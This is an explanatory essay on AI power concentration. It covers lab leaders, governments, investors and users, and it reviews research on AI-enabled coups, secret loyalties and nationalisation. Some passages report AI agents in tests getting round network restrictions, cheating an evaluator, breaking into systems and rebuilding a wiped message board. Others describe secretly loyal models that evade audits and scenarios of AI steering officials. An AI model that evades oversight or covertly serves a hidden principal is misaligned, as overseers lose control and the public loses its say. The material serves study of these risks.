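# Who Could Gain Power from Advanced AI Besides the Labs That Build It

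## What it means to control advanced AI and to benefit from it

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the work people now do for pay. If they succeed, the people who decide what the AI works on may not be the people who collect the income from it. The main worry is *power concentration*, in which a small number of people make most of the important decisions. The companies' leaders and staff are the obvious candidates to hold this power, since they will have the technology first. But governments could take the technology from them, investors and chip makers could end up with most of the money, rivals could catch up, the public could gain access to the technology, or a small group of outsiders could steal it.

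AI affects power mostly through labour. Large undertakings have always needed many people. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads such an undertaking has to convince those people that it is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce could skip that step. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of world output, and thinks a similar share could one day go to AI labour instead.

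### The basic terms

An *AI lab* is a company that trains *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The frontier therefore moves as the technology improves, and a lab that stopped improving its models would soon fall behind it.

*Model weights* are the numbers that define a model's behaviour. They capture what the model has learned in training, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. That computing power, usually called *compute*, consists of the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI. It is expensive. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $480 million.

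*Automated AI research* means AI systems designing and training better AI systems. An *intelligence explosion* is the very fast progress that could follow, with each generation of AI building a better one sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI was already producing much of the lab's code and might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. An intelligence explosion could put one lab far ahead of the rest. It could also stall, in which case, as 80,000 Hours notes, the other labs would catch up.

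### Five things to hold

At a real company, several parties control different aspects of its AI. We can illustrate this with Larkfield, an invented lab with one frontier model and 40 million customers.

| Holding | Who has it at Larkfield | What the holder could do alone | What the holder would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The say over training | The chief executive and five heads of research | Decide what the model refuses to do and whose instructions come first | Compute to train it on |
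| The weights | The company, on servers that a security team of thirty guards | Copy, retrain or publish the model | Compute to run it on |
| The compute | A cloud company that rents Larkfield its data centres | Cut Larkfield off, or rent the capacity to a rival | Weights, or researchers who can produce them |
| The legal claim to profits | Founders, staff and outside investors who own shares | Sell up, refuse to put in more money, vote on directors if the shares carry votes | Managers who will act on their wishes |
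| Access as a user | 40 million people and firms | Set the model tasks within Larkfield's rules, or take their custom elsewhere | Larkfield's continued permission |

The weights are the easiest of these to lose for good. If Larkfield publishes them, the model becomes an *open-weight model*, which anybody can download and run. The company cannot take that decision back, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of such releases. A thief who copied the weights would also have the current model, but not the people who know how to make the next one.

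Compute is different because chips are physical objects. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that few firms make them, and that a supplier or a state can detect them, count them and deny them to someone. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Free weights are therefore of limited use to someone without a data centre.

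People disagree about whether users hold any real control. The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be concentrated* distinguishes between concentration in who develops AI, who provides it as a service, and who directs what it does. It argues that a few organizations can develop and provide AI while many people direct it. Amazon, for example, owns its servers but makes money by renting them out, so in practice its customers decide what runs on them. One reader objected that a developer or host could cut everyone off once AI began to improve very quickly. The post's author replied that contracts, law and the loss of revenue would discourage this. That reply is persuasive as long as the company needs its customers' money, but it is much weaker if a lab can earn more by using its AI itself than by renting it out.

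The government is not in the table. By default it holds none of the five, but it can take any of them by passing a law, and the same author concedes that real control may have been "in the hands of the government all along".

### Control, benefit, transfer and widening

*Control over AI* means the ability to decide what developers train an AI system to do, who may use it and for what. At Larkfield, the six people who direct training hold most of this control, as long as the cloud company keeps its servers running and the state doesn't intervene. *Benefit from AI* means the income, services or security that a person gets from AI, with or without control over it. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns Larkfield shares benefits without having any say in what the model does, and so does a patient whose doctor uses the model. 80,000 Hours describes an extreme case, in which AI makes nearly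 everyone rich by today's standards but a handful of people make all the important decisions.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control more strictly. It requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and who answer for it if they fail to. On that definition, Larkfield's chief executive could have every formal power and still lack control, because the system moves faster than anyone can check it. The paper also finds "no single centre of control" over frontier AI. Labs build and decide, outside evaluators can look and warn, investors can withhold money, and governments can regulate inside their own borders.

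Control over AI is also different from power over other people. Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against resistance. In their account, extreme concentration of power requires three steps: AI lets a small group gain power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Larkfield's six could have the best model in the world without getting past the first step.

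A *transfer* moves control from one small group to another, while *widening* increases the number of people who have control or benefit. Suppose the government seizes Larkfield under an emergency law and replaces the six people who run it, the chief executive and the research heads, with six officials. Customers still pay the same price for the same service. This is a pure transfer, even though the new owner is public, because the number of people in control and the benefit to customers haven't changed. It would widen control only if courts, a legislature or voters could overrule the officials in practice.

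Now suppose that the government stays out and Larkfield makes its model free, increasing its users from 40 million to a billion. Many more people benefit, but the same six people still decide what the model will refuse and could withdraw it next month. Control can also spread without the benefits spreading. For example, Larkfield could let its customers vote on the model's rules without lowering the price.

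Real cases would be less clear-cut. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical scenario in which the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. The leading lab, "Apex AI", secures three of the seats and supplies the AI advisers on which the whole council relies, and its executives end up steering the decisions even though control has formally moved to a public body. 80,000 Hours also warns of the opposite failure, in which closer government oversight stops company executives from grabbing power but makes it easier for officials to do so.

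The lab itself could sometimes choose between transferring control and widening it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AI far beyond human ability gives power away, either by publishing its models or by handing the weights to political leaders. Handing the weights to a president would transfer control, while publishing them would widen it, at least among those who have the compute to run them.

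### Who might end up with the power

Writers name different candidates, partly because they count different kinds of actors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or person. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in their work on AI-enabled coups, name lab leaders, heads of state and military officials, who are individuals and small groups inside institutions. The distinction matters because "the United States gains power" could mean that 300 million people gain power or that one person does.

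Amodei's list consists of states and companies. It ranks them "in order of severity", judging by their access to AI, their existing political power and any history of repression:

1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies competitive in AI
3. non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

The countries in third place in Amodei's ranking have compute but little else. They could seize the data centres on their soil and run frontier models there, but they could not develop more advanced ones. AI companies have the data centres, the models, the expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. Amodei ranks them last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. As a lab's chief executive, he has an obvious interest in that ranking, and he admits that he finds the subject awkward. But Larkfield has no police force or courts, so his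 reason still deserves an answer on its merits.

Amodei's list and the one by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar both leave out investors, chip suppliers and ordinary users. Both lists cover people who might seize or abuse power, but someone can gain a great deal from AI without doing either.

The largest recent attempt to find out how seriously specialists take the danger is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 completed all three. The experts rated 24 risks, judging severity only in areas they knew. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking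 ahead to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. The experts estimated an 18.0% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that it would cause catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were, and an 11% chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When all participants picked their three greatest worries, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

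The percentages are best read as a measure of concern, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts tend to put higher odds on extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. The survey's wording is a bigger problem for working out who gains. The category was called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert who feared a dictator and one who feared a very rich chip company would have given points to the same item. The severity question also did not ask who would hold the power. The closest evidence is in the vulnerability ratings, where the panel agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. It judged the firms that supply compute and data to be the least vulnerable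 group across most of the 24 risks, but this does not mean that they would gain the most.

### The assumption that AI obeys

Asking which people would hold the power assumes that AI does what its operators want. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* makes this assumption explicitly and calls it "a tall ask". The post also quotes Davidson's comparison of two similar dangers. In both, somebody builds superhuman AI that seizes power, either for the small group that controls it or for itself. If the AI seizes power for itself, no human group holds it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a "loss of control scenario", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

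Obedient AI does not remove the first danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that surveillance, prediction and persuasion can all add to the influence of whoever runs the systems, even when the technology works as intended. But events in 2026 showed that AI systems do not always obey. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

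## The view that control stays with the leaders of AI labs

If AI does obey, the people best placed to benefit are those who already direct a leading lab. The strongest argument that they would keep control has four steps. First, AI takes over AI research. Second, the lab where this happens first pulls far ahead of the others. Third, its leaders keep the best systems to themselves. Fourth, the leaders no longer depend on staff who could refuse an order or report it, because AI does the work.

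*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) gives the fullest version of this view. The report describes how a small group could use AI to seize a country. It also covers presidents and generals, who could openly demand AI that obeys them. For lab leaders, its two most important ideas are exclusive access and secret loyalty.

### How one lab could leave the rest behind

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model, and automation is reaching these leaders'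 jobs last.

Pistillo and colleagues worry about loss of control, not human power grabs, and they consider the handover complete only when no human directs or approves anything. A chief executive who wanted to stay in power would have to stop just short of that and keep some ability to direct or approve what happens.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why a small lead might then become a large one. The top labs have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but if AI makes research much faster, those few months would contain far more progress. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's forecast of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone brings as much progress as three years did at recent rates. A lab four months behind could then be as far behind in ability as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT,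 which came out about three years later. The leader might then extend its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging its rivals or lobbying for restrictions on them.

### How many AI workers a lab could run

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how much labour such a lab would command. They start from a projection by the research group Epoch that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equivalent to 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Each chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and the estimate assumes that the company gets 40% of that in practice:

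100 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations per second

Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI achieves as much per operation as a brain does, the company could run this many copies:

- 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million, on the highest estimate for the brain
- 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion, on the lowest

The copies would work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800, so they would be equivalent to roughly 5 million to 50 billion human workers. Even the low figure would give one company a quarter as much labour as the world's research and development workforce, which is about 20 million full-time equivalents.

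The paper considers the upper end more plausible, partly because it expects AI to find ways of using compute more efficiently. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The calculation also assumes that every chip runs AI workers, leaving none for training new models or serving customers. Even if these caveats cut the low figure in half, the AI workforce would still be larger than Amazon's.

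### Exclusive access

*Exclusive access* means only a few people can use the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues expect it to arise both between labs and inside them. Labs already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably never offer the public a model's full abilities in hacking or weapons design. If progress speeds up, a delay of months will leave the public much further behind.

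Employees inside the lab have had access to powerful models because they needed them for their work. Once AI does the research, they no longer need that access. The company can then restrict it on security grounds, while the chief executive insists on an exception. In the extreme case, one person directs millions of superhuman systems, and outsiders don't know how capable those systems are. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson points out that a company has exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene substantially to get it.

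Human helpers limit a leader because they can refuse orders or reveal plans. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and whistleblowers expose companies. Davidson expects that asking a lab's staff to keep quiet about a coup would backfire. A leader whose AI systems do all the work wouldn't have to ask staff to keep quiet.

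This still leaves Amodei's point that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. The record of arms manufacturers seems to support his point. They build fighter planes, but Davidson knows of none that has used them to overthrow its government. He explains that the planes need pilots, who are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. But autonomous weapons would not need pilots, and a single dominant lab would not need to conspire with others. Cotra adds that a lab could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

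Davidson and colleagues also mention, but do not assess, a nonviolent route to power. A lab with a lasting monopoly could grow faster than the rest of the country until it owned most of the country's resources. It would then effectively be the government, possibly without ever having broken a law.

### Secret loyalty

A lab that supplies AI to the army or the civil service would control it only if the AI put the lab's wishes above its customer's. No army would knowingly buy such a system, so the loyalty would have to be secret. An AI system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for one person or group, as a spy does. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a hidden trigger that sets off one fixed behaviour, because a secretly loyal system would pursue that person's or group's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for.

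A secret loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next because each generation helps to build its successor. The first generation is the hardest to corrupt, since humans or other AI systems in the lab might notice and object. Once secretly loyal systems do the research, the person they serve can have them make the next generation loyal too. This could continue until the lab's models, or systems that those models designed, are running in government offices and military equipment. Humans could still stop it if they were overseeing the research, so the argument depends heavily on automation.

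In April 2025 the authors thought that deception trained into AI was basic and easy to discover. According to a 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models that audits based only on the models' outputs fail to detect. The paper also reports that a widely used frontier model consulted one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither finding comes close to a coup, but some models already have a disposition to favour one person.

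The step from the lab to the army is the weakest part of this argument, and Davidson says something similar on AXRP. A lab leader has to keep the secret for years, whereas a president can demand obedient AI in public and claim the legal authority to do so. Someone could also discover the secret long afterwards by running a new test on an old copy of the weights. Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of specialised systems, rather than identical robots that all run one lab's model, and he expects contractors and a security-conscious military to inspect them. He doesn't know whether a lab's AI could keep control of them all, and thinks it might be really hard.

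### A chief executive behind a committee

In October 2025, Alex Kastner turned the argument into a story, the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. It takes its setting and dates from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same forecasting group. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the field with its successive models Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5. Its chief executive wants to cure diseases and enrich the world, but he also likes being in charge and fears that the government is about to push him aside.

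| When | Who formally decides | What the chief executive holds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | OpenBrain's management | A private version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's management, which briefs a worried White House every week | The secret loyalty of the next model, Agent-4 |
| Rest of 2027 | An Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives, which reports to the President | One seat on the committee, and Agent-4 |
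| Early 2028 | The same committee, after the President has closed rival American projects and given OpenBrain their compute | Agent-5, which has inherited the loyalty and runs in all the data centres |
| Late 2028 | A newly elected president with close ties to the chief executive | A post as special adviser, and an AI throughout the economy and government that quietly promotes him |
| Afterwards | The President and Congress, in name | Effective rule, like a shogun beside a powerless emperor |

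On paper, control passes from the company to the state in late 2027. The officials on the committee decide by vote, and the chief executive loses his special privileges as a manager. But the AI that advises them works for him, so control never really passes to the state. One seat is enough to steer the committee, whereas the lab in 80,000 Hours' story about Apex AI needed three seats on the council. The public gets peace, prosperity and better medicine, but has no say in the arrangement.

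The story rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers solve *alignment* in time, meaning that AI ends up with the goals they intend.
2. Checking what goals an AI has remains difficult, so nobody catches the plot.
3. One company in one country is far ahead.
4. The chief executive is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes.

Kastner leaves readers to judge the fourth for themselves. People in the industry have taken it seriously for years. In an email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned against giving the company a structure that would let one of its founders become a dictator. More recently, Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported Amodei's unease at how power in the industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident. That unease may restrain Amodei, but it doesn't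 bind his successors. The person in charge also need not start out wanting to rule. Davidson and colleagues think it more plausible that someone first seeks a moderate amount of power and then goes further.

The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI does not take over by itself. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the overall chance is 1% to 10%. The guesses would be higher if they included small groups as well as lone rulers.

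In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. Only about 8 of those percentage points come from scenarios in which company leaders take control, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by a company or by the government's own leaders, at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". These estimates show little more than that informed people take the possibility seriously.

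### Whether a leader could trust the AI

Kastner's first two assumptions are in tension, as the scenario acknowledges. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, the chief executive can't tell whether it is serving him or using him until it no longer needs him. He would have to risk everything on loyalty he can't verify, and a cautious person might well decide not to.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued to Davidson that lab leaders already have comfortable lives, so even a 5% chance that their AI has plans of its own ought to deter them from a coup. Davidson replied that a company may have much better tests than outsiders do, so an AI that could fool outsiders might not fool the company. He added that a leader who was about to release the model anyway has already accepted most of the risk. Filan countered that a coup would mean spreading the AI faster and further than planned, especially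 in the military. Davidson thought this was a good point and agreed that worry about misaligned AI would make a company hesitate.

Davidson's answer works only if the lab's tests are good and everyone else's are worse. Current evidence suggests that tests are poor everywhere. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that developers deliberately trained to have the wrong goals. This makes a hidden loyalty easier to imagine, but it should also make a would-be ruler less confident that the AI is loyal to them. An overconfident leader might go ahead anyway, and would then lose control to the AI.

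Outsiders would also have some advantages. The May 2026 post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than an AI that develops bad goals by accident. A secret loyalty has a human beneficiary, so investigators can test for loyalty to each likely candidate. By the post's count, perhaps 25 candidates are high-priority, including the leaders of AI companies. Exposing a plot also removes the person behind it, whereas accidental misalignment can recur in the next training run. A secret loyalty in one lab's model is also unlikely to exist in another lab's, so a government could buy models from several labs and use them to check each other.

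That last defence is the strongest while the labs have similar capabilities. It fails if one lab pulls far ahead, because the others' models would then be too weak to check the leader's. According to the post, such a lead is more likely than not. Most of the argument that lab leaders will keep control therefore depends on Kastner's third assumption. With two or three labs at a similar level, a secret is much harder to keep and no company has exclusive access to the best AI.

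### How far manipulation can shift political power

In Kastner's story the chief executive never uses force. Agent-5 writes his speeches, gives his rivals slightly worse advice and makes favourable stories about him a little more prominent on social media. One sceptical reader guessed that such subtle methods could hardly multiply his odds of becoming ruler by more than ten, so a chance of one in a thousand would rise to only about one in a hundred. The reader argued that many other people are fighting for power and would notice if they suddenly began to lose. The reader compared Agent-5 with TikTok, which had great influence over what people saw but probably could not have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in office.

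Kastner replied that Agent-5 would know what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them at once. The chief executive would also start with wealth and fame. Another participant argued that Agent-5 would not need to be a political genius because millions of copies of it would be working, just as a million competent humanoid robots might defeat an army that a single robot would have to be extraordinary to beat.

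The sceptic then learned that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as far beyond any human at politics, and accepted that an AI this skilled would probably succeed. So the disagreement was mostly about how good AI would be at politics by then. Another reader objected that research shows AI can nudge large groups of people, but doesn't show that it can get a particular official to do a particular thing.

The evidence so far fits that objection. Davidson describes an experiment by University of Zurich researchers in which AI wrote personalised arguments on an online debating forum and scored near the top for persuasiveness. But changing a stranger's opinion on a forum is much easier than getting a rival politician to give up power. The latter takes strategic planning, which Davidson expects AI to become good at later than coding or mathematics because it is harder to train. If AI does develop political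 skill late, a lab leader would have to rely for longer on weapons or money, which are easier for a government to see.

### A few leaders, not the whole staff

Even if every step of the argument holds, most people at the winning lab do not gain control, because the argument relies on the leaders no longer needing them. Some specialists would matter for a while. Davidson thinks those who shape a model's character late in training are best placed to plant a secret loyalty, especially if they work with those who test it. Kastner allows that a chief executive might recruit a few lieutenants, such as the heads of security and alignment. But each additional helper is someone who could reveal the plot, and capable AI makes helpers less necessary. Davidson and colleagues think the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI after a coup. An engineer at the winning lab might be rich if the company's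 shares kept their value, but would have no more say over the AI than a customer.

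## The view that governments will take control

People who expect governments to take control point out that even a lab with a handful of human managers and millions of AI workers has to keep its data centres somewhere, and the government of that place has police, courts and an army. They add that a state will want to control anything that decides military strength, and that it can act while it is still stronger than any lab.

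Seth Herd's *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) explains why governments might want to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as a person. Politicians may be slow to see what AGI could do, but Herd expects national-security officials to see it sooner because their job is to think about the balance of power. By his account, past government efforts slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed with cryptography. AI resembles both nuclear weapons and cryptography, because data centres are as hard to hide as uranium plants but model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software.

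A government could start to take control of AI labs without passing a law. Herd imagines two officials who visit each leading lab, say that their bosses would like to follow its progress, and add that nobody wants to get Congress involved. They ask politely, but with an implied threat of prosecution under laws on military technology. A chief executive could hide the lab's progress or fight in court, but Herd thinks that either would only delay government control. To avoid it permanently, the lab would have to become overwhelmingly powerful before the government could react.

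Herd admits having no expertise in law or government and took the summary of relevant statutes from AI chatbots, so the legal part of the argument is weak. The part about physical control is stronger because officials know where the staff and most of the chips are.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected a few more leaps in capability and a frightening demonstration, such as AI that hacks critical systems, to convince officials that AI far beyond human ability was close. Congress would then provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected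 the labs' relationship with the government to resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin with the Pentagon, so the researchers would not have to become civil servants.

Aschenbrenner gave two main reasons why governments would have to take control. First, a private company could not stop Chinese spies from copying its model weights, so it would need help from the intelligence agencies and would have to accept vetting and monitoring in return. Second, a chief executive should not command such AI, just as one should not command a nuclear arsenal. He compared the likely timing with early 2020, when the US government seemed to ignore Covid and then, within weeks, shut down the country and approved spending worth more than a tenth of national output. That response is good evidence that a frightened government can spend money quickly, but weaker evidence that it can quickly take over a research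 programme.

Some lab leaders take the idea seriously. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he didn't think nationalisation was likely on the current trajectory.

Only the early part of the forecast has come true so far. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the announcement gave the force no stated powers, that it followed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, and that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force started work with a 120-day deadline and told labs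 to report incidents. The federal government is paying attention, but the labs are still separate private companies, and the forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true.

### The levers, from contracts to seizure

*Soft nationalisation* means that a government directs a company through contracts, rules, threats or part-ownership but leaves it in private hands. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun in this sense. The term is loose when applied to mild government influence, since most industries have regulators and sell to the state without anyone calling them nationalised. It is more useful for cases where a company keeps its name and shareholders but officials make the important decisions.

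| Lever | What the government does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Buys models or pays for special versions | Access, on terms the lab accepts |
| Testing and release rules | Examines models before the public gets them | Information, and a veto if it can block a release |
| Export controls | Requires a licence to send chips, models or know-how abroad | A veto over foreign customers |
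| Purchasing bans | Stops its agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from using a lab's products | Pressure on the lab, at the cost of its own access |
| Defense Production Act | Orders a company to serve the government first | Access without the lab's consent, and some command over output |
| Part-ownership | Takes shares | Income, and a vote or veto if the shares carry one |
| Full seizure | Takes over the assets and the management | Command, including over training |

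**Contracts** are the mildest form of government control because the lab can decline them. When asked in 2026 whether OpenAI's government contracts would oblige it to hand over an AGI, its head of national security partnerships answered, "No. We control which models we deploy," according to SoylentNews. That position is harder to maintain once an army relies on the models, as Anthropic found in its 2026 dispute with the US Department of War over military uses of its AI.

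**Testing and release rules** could give the government a veto, but the American ones are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in May Trump had been about to sign a version with a 90-day window. He cancelled hours beforehand, after calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies the rule was meant to check, and from the investor David Sacks. They argued that it would slow American labs in their competition with China.

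The government can also get what it wants from labs without a formal rule. Soon after the order, it had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a public model, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) concludes that officials, cloud companies and labs improvised the decision, and that nobody had settled who had the authority to make it.

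**Export controls** restrict what a lab provides to foreign customers, but not what it does at home. They could still stop a lab from publishing its model weights, because people in other countries could download them. **Purchasing bans** hurt a lab that depends on government business or whose customers depend on it, but a lab with plenty of other buyers could withstand one.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president designate goods as critical and strategic, and businesses must then accept the government's contracts for them. President Biden used it lightly in 2023, to make developers of powerful models report safety tests and large computing clusters. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a president uses the Act far more aggressively, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to the leading company. It is much less clear that the Act would let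 a president dictate how a lab trains its models.

**Part-ownership** can bring in money without control, but a "golden share" gives its holder special rights, such as a veto over major decisions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts a dozen American companies in which the government has direct stakes or golden shares. It reports that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. A similar share in a lab might let officials decide when the lab releases a model.

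Full seizure of a lab would raise disputes over compensation, intellectual property and the constitution, and some leading labs are parts of much larger companies. But it could still happen. In September 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac over a weekend and replaced both chief executives. A profitable lab would have more resources to resist a takeover than those companies, which were failing. Congress had also passed a law that July to allow the government to take them over.

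The Cairo Review expects the United States to climb this ladder in stages. First it would demand information, then make some training and releases conditional on its permission, then build the labs into military and intelligence work. It would consider seizure only if all that failed or a crisis struck. Four things could speed up the climb:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology
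- a big advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The Chinese government needs fewer new powers to control AI labs. It can already steer private labs through Communist Party channels, model registration, data rules and the allocation of compute, so ownership is a poor guide to who controls a Chinese lab. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will avoid seizing the labs because a lab that lost its best engineers, or worked mainly to satisfy officials, could fall behind.

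### Which people inside the state would gain

If a state did take control, somebody in it would have to give the AI its orders. Today a president who wants to break the law needs soldiers and civil servants to go along with it. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit through *singular loyalty*, which means openly designing an AI workforce to obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. A head of state could ask for this loyalty in public, as commander-in-chief, while a lab leader who wanted to control an army's AI would have to hide it.

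Their military example begins with rising tension between two powers. Officials buy robots to replace soldiers and face great pressure to deploy them fast. The head of state insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations, including orders that help a coup. In a civilian example, a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow the change.

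A coup would not require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so an officer in charge of one automated force might be the one to gain power. They expect strong pressure for military AI to follow the law, but worry that a determined leader in a crisis could overcome that pressure.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command. He trusts the state with such AI because old institutions keep its power in check, and one of his examples is generals who refuse illegal orders. That check disappears if the troops are machines that do not refuse. It could survive if the machines were also trained to refuse illegal orders, and *AI 2027* points out that developers who can make AI loyal to a person can very likely make it loyal to the law. Much would then depend on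 a few lines of the AI's specification and who had the authority to write them.

### Committees of officials and executives

Governments and labs might also share control through a joint committee. *AI 2027* and 80,000 Hours both describe such a committee, but they differ on who ends up with the real power.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets an Oversight Committee in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that its newest model may be working against the company. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The scenario then splits. In the branch where the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, the President closes the rival projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders get a place in the project in return for their support.

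The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's basic rules. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so none of them can easily use it to plot against the rest. The researchers have also switched to models whose reasoning they can read. This makes it much harder to give the AI a secret loyalty, which is what let the chief executive rule alone in Kastner's variation on this story.

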